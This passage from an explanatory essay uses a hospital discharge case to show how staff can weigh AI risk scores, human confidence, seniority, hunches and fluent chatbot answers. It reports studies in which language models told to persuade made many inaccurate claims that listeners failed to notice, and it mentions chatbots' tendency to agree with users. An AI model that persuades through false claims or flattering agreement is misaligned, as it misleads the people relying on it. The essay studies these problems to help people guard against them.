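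When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimate was higher with the AI than without it, whereas the ideal reasoner's would have been lower. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. They say many more should go to a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists could learn to combine the AI's figure correctly with their own judgment.

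This AI dates from 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with it, so the results don't show that AI assistance fails everywhere. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found neglect of the AI's advice in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words, so the problem isn't limited to radiologists or numerical predictions. Behaviour on the job may change with time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lung, disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply after its introduction and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI or started deferring to it too easily.

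### Which cases to leave to people

A person needs stronger evidence to override a confident AI than an unsure one. When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold odds are 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to override an AI that is 90% sure, but only 1.5 to override one that is 60% sure. This suggests letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to people.

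In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested the idea on fact-checking. About 1,500 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had recalibrated its scores by sorting them into 200 groups and using the share of true statements in each. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it, but between those values they did better. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

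The researchers then tried several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI on its own would have been right about 73.3% of the time. People improved on that by taking over the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases made almost no difference, presumably because a probability near 50% contains little information.

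These participants also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason from the radiologists. They responded fairly well to its probability but were far too sure of their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting neglect of the AI. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is only a guess, because it rests on one experiment with each group.

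The August 2026 version of the study estimates what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol is right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best arrangement still leaves 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but this improves accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Sol rarely reports low confidence, and on most of the statements left to people, they are only slightly more accurate than Sol.

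On the ward, the mistakes differ in how much harm they do, so the uncertain scores that a person should review are those near 14%, not 50%. At a score of 10%, new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is enough to change the decision, while at 1% the ratio must be 16.5. The ward still shouldn't automate every discharge with a low score, because a person may know of the equivalent of a broken leg even when the system is confident.

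### Checking before deciding

At a 14% risk of relapse, the average loss is 0.84 if the nurse discharges the patient and 0.86 if she keeps him, so the options are almost equal. Before choosing, she could ring the pharmacist and ask whether he has been collecting his medicine. Among the hospital's past patients without a carer, 7.5% of the 80 who had collected theirs relapsed, compared with 40% of the 20 who hadn't.

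If he has collected it, she can send him home, with an average loss of 0.45. If he hasn't, she should keep him, with an average loss of 0.60. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average loss from asking before deciding is 0.48. The call therefore reduces the average loss by 0.36, so she should make it unless the call itself adds a loss of more than about a third of a needless night.

Checking is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this into a rule with two thresholds: the doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For patients without a carer, uncollected medicine has a likelihood ratio of 4.1 and collected medicine 0.5. If those ratios held at other levels of risk,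 a free phone call would be worth making for patients whose risk is between about 4% and 25%. The range would be narrower for a call that took up staff time.

### Where the ratio comes from

All these calculations need a likelihood ratio, and the nurse will seldom have one. Even the hospital's table of 1,000 patients gives only a rough estimate. The ratio of 3.1 is based on 14 relapses among patients without a carer, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.0. The patient's risk could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 21%, a range that includes the threshold.

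The ratio for several facts together is harder still to work out, because you can't simply multiply the separate ratios. Among all 1,000 patients, uncollected medicine has a ratio of 2.8. Multiplying that by the 3.1 for a missing carer would put a patient with both problems at about 32%, but the table shows 40%, because uncollected medicine is a worse sign when nobody is at home to notice. When facts overlap, multiplying their ratios instead makes the risk look too high.

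The radiology experiment shows how much work a proper estimate takes. Agarwal and colleagues needed radiologists to assess the same patients with and without the AI to find the ratio of the AI's prediction given what a radiologist already knew. They couldn't observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they used her stated probabilities for several conditions instead. They had to assume that those probabilities captured everything her reading shared with the AI's.

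A rough ratio is often enough on the ward. The nurse can estimate how many of 100 similar patients who relapsed would have had this fact true of them, and how many of 100 who stayed well. If she guesses 60 and 5, the ratio is 12, and she could be wrong by a factor of three and still be right to keep him. If she guesses 30 and 25, the ratio is 1.2, and he should go home. If the ratio is close to the threshold of 3.2 and she can't check further, she should act on her best estimate, because uncertainty about the risk doesn't by itself favour either choice.

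## What a person's confidence and seniority are worth

The senior doctor has no new fact to offer, but he is certain, and he has seen far more patients than anyone else on the ward. His certainty and his experience could each be evidence. If he tends to feel certain about patients who later relapse and relaxed about those who don't, his certainty helps predict relapse just as a missing carer does, and the hospital can work out a likelihood ratio for it in the same way.

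Suppose that, among past patients the system scored at a 5% risk of relapse, the doctor objected with certainty to discharging 60% of those who relapsed and 50% of those who didn't. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, so his certainty raises this patient's risk from 5% to 5.9%. Keeping the patient in makes sense only if the risk is above 14.3%. For the doctor's certainty to justify an override by itself, the ratio would have to be about 3.2, as it would be if he had objected with certainty to 32% of the patients who relapsed and 10% of the others.

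Being certain less often wouldn't by itself raise the ratio. If he had been certain about 6% of the patients who relapsed and 5% of the others, it would still be 1.2.

### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

A person's confidence, like a system's scores, can be calibrated, meaning that she is right 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. Even uncalibrated confidence can be useful if it is higher when she is right than when she is wrong.

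Suppose two doctors each judge 100 yes-or-no cases and get 70 right. One says she is 70% sure every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help anyone identify the 30 wrong answers. The other says he is 99% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 90% sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right. He is badly overconfident, but his confidence is much more useful, because anyone who knows his record can read his "99%" as 90% and his "90%" as 50%.

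Researchers use the area under the curve to judge court tools, and it can measure this ability in people too. In this case, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first doctor and 0.74 for the second. A hospital can correct overconfidence with a conversion table, but it can't learn anything from the confidence of someone who is equally sure of everything. The same is true of the confidence an AI system states.

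### How sure doctors are when they are wrong

In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer extra diagnostic tests, so a doctor who is sure of a wrong answer may not order a test that would reveal the mistake.

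Physiotherapists showed a similar pattern with virtual patients in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025). Their confidence averaged 76 for an easy case and 63 for a difficult one. In the difficult case, no more than 42% of them chose the same diagnosis, so most must have been wrong whichever diagnosis was correct.

People's sense of how hard a case is may be a better guide to their accuracy than their confidence. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), an experiment with trainee doctors in internal medicine, differences in the trainees' average confidence accounted for only about 3% of the differences in their average accuracy, so a confident trainee was hardly more likely to be good at the task than a hesitant one. But the cases they got right seemed less complex to them, and took them less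 effort, than the ones they got wrong. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of melanoma on the face, accuracy also didn't seem to follow confidence, but it roughly followed how difficult the participants thought each case was. "How hard is this one?" may therefore be a more useful question for the senior doctor than "How sure are you?"

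Some people are surer than others about nearly everything. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a stable trait, related to ability but distinct from it. If the senior doctor is certain about nine patients in ten, the ward learns very little from his certainty about this one, and would learn more if a colleague who is rarely certain felt the same way. The ward should therefore compare a doctor's confidence with that doctor's usual level.

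### Why listeners believe confident speakers

Listeners seldom make this adjustment. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to assess two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. His confidence made them think he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often about which stocks would rise. Price and Stone call this assumption the *confidence heuristic*.

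Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. The adviser who gave each stock a 70% chance has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while the one who gave each a 95% chance has a penalty of 0.27. They were right equally often, but the second adviser's extra confidence made his forecasts worse. It may also have persuaded the client to choose him.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Such variation is a sensible thing to look for, because someone whose confidence never varies can't be separating easy cases from hard ones. However, an adviser who knew people looked for it could easily fake it.

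### Following the more confident of two people

If two people disagree and have no other way to settle it, they might go with whoever is surer. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of people who each had to say which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability outperformed their better member, even without being told which answers were right. In another experiment, partners saw each other's choices and learned the right answer each time, but couldn't tell each other how sure they were. Those pairs did no better than their better member.

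The benefit depends on the two people being about equally good. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their sensitivities, meaning how well each can detect small differences between the displays, the results fitted the formula

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two equally good observers are together about 1.4 times as sensitive as either is alone. If one is only a third as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 94% of the better one's sensitivity, and she should decide by herself. Pairing up helps only if the weaker observer has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. To test this, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display. When the weaker member's sensitivity fell below 40% of the stronger one's, most pairs did worse than their better member.

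The loss can occur even when both people report their confidence honestly. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012), by the same group, explains that a statement of confidence combines how strong the evidence looked with how reliable the observer is. Someone who is fairly sure may have seen a small difference clearly or a large one poorly, and the listener can't tell which. If one observer's vision is three times as noisy as the other's, adding up their confidence gives the noisier observer three times the influence he should have. A ward would have to know both doctors' track records to correct for this.

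Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found a similar benefit without any conversation. People did the same task alone, and he then paired them on paper and took the more confident answer each time. He first adjusted the confidence ratings so that generally confident people didn't count for more. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with an average of 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

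He then looked at tasks in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Some of the questions were deliberately misleading.

| Answers used | Right on questions most people got right | Right on questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better member's | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The more confident | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The less confident | 79.3% | 31.9% |

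People were more confident when they chose the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. Many people wrongly think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so when one person says Sydney and another says Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat argues that people draw on the same clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind all point to one answer. When those shared clues are misleading, people feel confident in the wrong answer.

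This is a problem for the senior doctor, because an AI system helps most in the cases that most doctors misread. If Koriat's result holds for medical charts as well as for questions about lines and capital cities, doctors will be most confident in the wrong answer in those cases. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting in The Psychologist, asked whether anyone could recognise such misleading problems in advance. A hospital can at least check afterwards, for each kind of case, whether doctors' confident objections were right more often than their hesitant ones.

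Discussing a question can help people more than seeing each other's confidence ratings. Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions alone, after seeing a partner's answer and confidence, and after a discussion. When at least one partner was habitually confident, discussion improved accuracy more than seeing the partner's answer and rating. When neither was, the two worked equally well. Working together also made people more confident overall, and the researchers note that in earlier studies this happened even when accuracy didn't improve. So if the senior doctor and his colleague are more confident after talking, the ward shouldn't treat the increase as evidence that they're right.

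### What seniority adds

The senior doctor's rank doesn't depend on whether the patient relapses, so rank by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1. It can matter only if his objection predicts relapse better than a junior doctor's. Suppose senior doctors object to discharging 30% of the patients who relapse and 20% of those who don't, while junior doctors object to discharging 24% and 20% of the same groups, respectively. A senior doctor's objection then raises a 5% risk of relapse to 7.3%, and a junior doctor's raises it to 5.9%. To find the real figures, the hospital would have to compare both groups of doctors' past objections with patient outcomes.

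Colleagues' opinions are a poor substitute for such a comparison. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The experts predicted how well they and one another would do on factual questions from their own field, then answered five to ten of them.

Workshop participants agreed closely about who would do well, sometimes after hearing only a one-minute introduction from each person. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop. Yet the ratings predicted accuracy only weakly, and the link wasn't strong enough to rule out chance in any workshop. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing can identify the most accurate people.

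Their figures are still consistent with a small effect. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions. In most workshops, the better-regarded experts were slightly more accurate. Pooling all six gives a correlation of about 0.2, which is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. If the correlation is real, the better regarded of two experts will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

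Burgman and colleagues found that, after a structured discussion, a group's average answer was about as good as the best-regarded person's original answer or better, except in one workshop where that person did slightly better. The comparison favors the group, because the best-regarded person answered before the discussion, which improved accuracy in every workshop. Even so, ward staff would probably learn more if several of them estimated the risk separately, discussed it and estimated again than if they deferred to the senior doctor.

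Seniority may not predict who makes good use of an AI system. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined how the accuracy of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays changed when they had an AI's predictions. Some improved and others got worse, but years of experience didn't reliably predict who would improve, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. The AI's accuracy mattered more. Its predictions slightly improved the radiologists' estimates when its error was small, and made them much worse when its error was large.

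Radiologists' accuracy without the AI didn't reliably predict who would benefit from it either. A radiologist who misjudges a case through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without help. If researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, the AI will therefore seem to help the weakest radiologists most. Yu and colleagues found this false pattern in their own data, and it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. A hospital could make the same mistake if it sent its worst performers for AI training and credited the training for all their improvement.

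Later reviews haven't settled whether experience matters. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) includes several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many of the groups it compares had only one reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis on finding small growths in the lung, includes only one study of senior readers' gains in sensitivity, so it warns against comparing them with juniors' gains.

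Benefiting from an AI's help is also a different skill from knowing when to override it. The bail study is closer to the question on the ward, and the better and worse judges in that study had similar experience.

### Rank as the right to decide

Hospitals also let senior doctors make the final decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Somebody has to answer to the family if things go wrong, and a ward can't discharge patients if every disagreement stays unresolved. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, NHS guidance last reviewed in April 2023, leaves the clinician with ultimate responsibility for decisions made with an AI system's support.

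That responsibility determines who decides, but it doesn't affect how likely the patient is to relapse. The senior doctor may have the right to keep the patient in, and the staff may have to go along with it, whether the risk is 5% or 20%. If the staff treat his rank as evidence, they may give his certainty more weight than the nurse's news about the carer, which is the only new information anyone has.

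The ward can record the estimate and the decision separately, with the name of the person responsible for each. If the senior doctor keeps a patient admitted despite a low estimate, the notes will show that he used his authority, and the hospital can later review how such decisions turned out.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Asking for a stated fact has a serious drawback. An experienced doctor may notice something in a patient's colour, walk or way of answering without being able to say what it is. If the system has only the chart, this is information it lacks, just like the carer's departure. A ward that accepts only reasons people can write down will lose that information. It will also favour articulate people and tempt everyone else to make up a reason, perhaps by pointing to the missed appointments.

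In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly without knowing how. They agreed that two conditions must hold, however confident the person feels. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues from long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

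Kahneman had seen how unreliable a feeling of confidence can be when he served in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training tackle a group task on an obstacle field, and formed clear opinions about who would make a good leader. Months later, they compared these opinions with reports from the training school and found that the opinions were only slightly better than guesses, but they still felt just as sure about the next group.

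Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters are in a better position because they find out within days whether each forecast was right. A nurse who senses that a patient will get worse overnight finds out by morning. The senior doctor gets much poorer feedback on his hunches about relapse. A patient he discharges may relapse months later and go to another hospital, and if he keeps a patient in, he can't learn whether that patient would have relapsed after discharge. The same person could therefore have excellent hunches about tonight but poor ones about the next six months.

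Kahneman and Klein's conditions show only whether someone could have learned to make good predictions. We would have to check this doctor's record to see whether he has.

### Using and testing hunches

Even without a record, a hunch can be a good reason to look again. Health Education England encourages clinicians to question predictions that go against their intuition, even when they have good reason to trust the AI system in general. The system's accuracy can fall sharply for patients outside the range it was built for, and its mistakes may not resemble human ones. But the guidance warns against dismissing such predictions automatically, because the system may have picked up a pattern that a person would miss.

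This is good advice if questioning a prediction means checking it. A phone call to the patient's sister takes little time and may replace a vague worry with a fact. The guidance doesn't cover what to do when the call turns up nothing and the doctor is still uneasy. If his past hunches have a known likelihood ratio, he can use it. Otherwise he is disagreeing without a new fact, and the default should stand.

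To find the ratio, the doctor has to record whether he is uneasy about each patient before anyone knows the outcome, because a list drawn up afterwards would contain mostly the hunches that came true. He should also do this before he sees the system's score, because afterwards his confidence will partly reflect his confidence in the system. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals before and after seeing suggestions from an old image-recognition model. Their average confidence rose from 43% to 57%, and their accuracy also rose.

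Suppose two doctors each do this for 400 patients the system scored at 5%, of whom 20 relapse.

| | Uneasy about, of the 20 who relapsed | Uneasy about, of the 380 who didn't | Likelihood ratio | Risk when uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 12 | 190 | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Second doctor | 10 | 38 | 5 | 21% |

The first doctor sensed trouble in most of the patients who relapsed, but he was also uneasy about half of those who stayed well, so his hunches are nearly worthless. The second doctor's unease is enough to keep a patient in, even if she can't give a reason for it. Her ratio is a rough estimate, though. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 8.5, so it may fall just short of the 3.2 she needs.

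If the doctors act on their hunches, the test has the selective labels problem. The hospital could instead collect hunches from staff who see the patients but have no part in the discharge decision, and keep those hunches sealed until the outcomes are known. This works better for mild unease than for alarm, because staff who believe a patient is in danger should speak up.

The hospital could also test hunches by checking whether they lead to relevant new facts. Whenever a doctor felt uneasy about a patient, a colleague would ask about that patient's carer, medicine and follow-up appointments. The colleague would ask the same questions about a randomly chosen patient with the same score, without knowing which of the two had caused the unease. If the colleague found a relevant new fact about 30% of the patients who worried the doctor and only 10% of the others, the doctor would be noticing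 something real. The ward would have some results within days, and could apply the override test to the new facts.

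## What a fluent or confident AI answer is worth

The senior doctor's colleague has argued so well for keeping the patient in hospital that nobody on the ward can answer him. A chatbot could produce an equally good case for sending the patient home in seconds. The staff need to know whether a good argument is a sign that the answer is right. Philosophers asked this about human experts well before chatbots existed.

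### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and doesn't know enough to settle the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications;
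- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric statements, which a novice can't check, and exoteric statements, which she can check now or later. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she can seldom judge the argument. But if an expert forecasts that a patient will relapse within a year, anyone on the ward can check the forecast when the year is over, so people who can't follow the expert's reasoning can still use the expert's track record.

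Goldman thinks a novice can also take it as some sign that one expert knows more if that expert answers every objection in a debate and the other can't. Quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has already thought the objections through, but Goldman calls such replies "problematic indicators" because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

These signs are weaker still with a chatbot. It can reply to every objection immediately, whether or not the reply is any good, so the senior doctor could lose an argument with it about a chart he has read correctly. Agreement between chatbots can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. Similarly, three chatbots trained on much of the same text may be only a little better than one. Exam scores are a kind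 of qualification, but they mostly measure how well a model answers exam questions. A chatbot's tendency to agree with the user is a bias the novice would want to know about. The track record is the most useful of the five signs for a chatbot, but also the hardest to establish.

### Why good writing tells the reader so little

People have some reason to trust a clear explanation. Someone who understands a subject can usually explain it better than someone who is bluffing, and a reader who follows every sentence easily finds nothing to make her doubt it. Suppose 80% of junior doctors who understand a case present it fluently, compared with 40% of those who don't. A fluent presentation then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of junior doctors usually understand such cases, a fluent presentation raises the chance that the doctor understands this one from 50% to 67%.

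Now suppose a chatbot writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 1.01, so a reader who gave an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 50.3% when she sees that it is fluent. If she reacts as she would to a junior doctor, she will raise it to 67%. She would learn more from a muddled answer, because muddled answers are twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones, but she would hardly ever see one.

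Training partly explains why chatbots write this way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often tune models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The researchers also suggest that readers who don't examine an explanation closely may judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise.

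### What explanations do to readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

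The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. The readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of it from the prose.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people surer of the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Both are close to chance, probably in part because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence.

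People who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They overrode the model 18% of the time. When they did, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. These models are old and answered only about half of the chosen questions correctly, but people without special knowledge did slightly worse by overriding them.

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations and links to sources might also help. They gave 308 people factual questions that most participants in a pilot study had got wrong. Everyone saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong, with one, both or neither of these features. The last column of the table shows people's accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

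| What came with the answer | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When the AI gave only an answer, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Several earlier experiments with older kinds of AI, including one by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, had also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong.

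Explanations can still raise accuracy if the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 63% to 72%. But that gain would come from following a good source more often, which people could do without reading the explanation.

On their own, sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less, even though people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Trusting an answer because it has links is risky. The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources.

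Three of the twelve wrong explanations also contradicted themselves, while none of the twelve right ones did. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People relied less on the contradictory answers than on other wrong ones. Contradictions are therefore worth looking for, but their absence is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In this small set, consistent explanations were only 1.3 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

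To create the wrong explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Its explanations were much like those it gave when they simply asked the question. The nurse can use the same method. If a chatbot has made a convincing case for discharge, she can open a new session and ask for the best case for keeping the patient in. If the second case is just as convincing, she can't tell much about which is right from how convincing they are.

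### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an argument full of facts is safer than one that relies on style. In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers gave the models various instructions for changing people's minds, then used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

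Telling a model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with a different instruction.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly six or seven false claims. The average was between five and six claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one false claim.

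Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI changed people's opinions more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had three weeks' notice, chose the issues they expected to argue best and could win cash prizes. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

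The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. When the researchers made it write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the result fits the experiment in which the AI wrote less and more slowly.

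People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Watching for an overconfident tone would not have helped them, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

These studies were about political opinions, and the researchers told the models to persuade people, which a hospital presumably wouldn't do. Still, readers who can't pick out false claims about public policy may not do much better with unfamiliar medicine. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, but on a ward, someone will usually have acted on the answer long before its effect fades.

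### When the AI states a probability

A hospital can compare a chatbot's stated confidence, such as 95%, with outcomes. For example, it could ask the chatbot 300 yes-or-no questions about past cases and record the confidence stated with each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 2.0 |

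Steyvers and colleagues summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The gaps here are 5, 15 and 15 points, so the error is 11.7 points. This chatbot is overconfident, but its "95%" is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so that figure is much better evidence than fluent writing. The staff can read it as 80%.

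The table would be valid only for this version of the chatbot and for similar questions. Using the models' internal probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while the small version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. The confidence a model states in words has tended to be less accurate than these probabilities, but it is usually the only measure a chatbot's user has.

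The results also don't show how well calibrated newer models are. The strongest model in the fact-checking study, GPT-5.6 Sol, rarely reported low confidence, which makes its wrong answers hard to pick out. Until the hospital has made its own table, it has no reason to give "95% sure" more weight than any other phrase in the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when it was low. Readers became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers didn't improve, presumably because they knew too little to find better ones. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to the nurse, who can phone someone to check.

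Experts may react differently to a bare number. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications during the 2022 admissions round at a selective American university. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models differed only in which past years' applications were used to train them, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

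The experiment tested whether officers' decisions depended on which of two equally defensible scores they happened to see. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers saw a single score with no range or warning, so the experiment doesn't show how experts respond when they can see how uncertain an AI is.

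The score may still have made a difference. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the results are consistent with an increase of up to about one percentage point, which would be a quarter more admissions. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but discounted small differences. Discounting small differences would be more sensible, since a score of 7 means less to someone who knows that an equally good model might have given a 5. A hospital could give its staff the same information by showing a second model's estimate beside the 5%.

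### Checking an answer claim by claim

Goldman's distinction between what a novice can and can't check suggests a practical way to read a long answer:

1. Split it into claims that could each be true or false.
2. Mark the claims that are new to you.
3. Among those, find the ones on which the conclusion depends, by asking whether it would change if the claim were false.
4. Verify them against something other than the chatbot.
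5. Ignore the rest of the prose.

The nurse has already taken the familiar claims into account, so reading them again in good prose shouldn't change her mind. An error in one of them is still a useful warning, because an answer that gets the patient's age wrong may be wrong about other things. The third step saves time. Nobody on a ward can verify 37 claims, but a recommendation seldom depends on more than two or three.

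Suppose the nurse tells a chatbot that the carer has left, and it replies with three polished paragraphs in favour of discharge. She finds four claims in them.

| Claim | New to her? | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient no longer has a carer at home | No | Yes |
| Long hospital stays can make people less independent | No | No |
| Relapse often begins with poor sleep | Yes | No |
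| He has collected his medicine every month | Yes | Yes |

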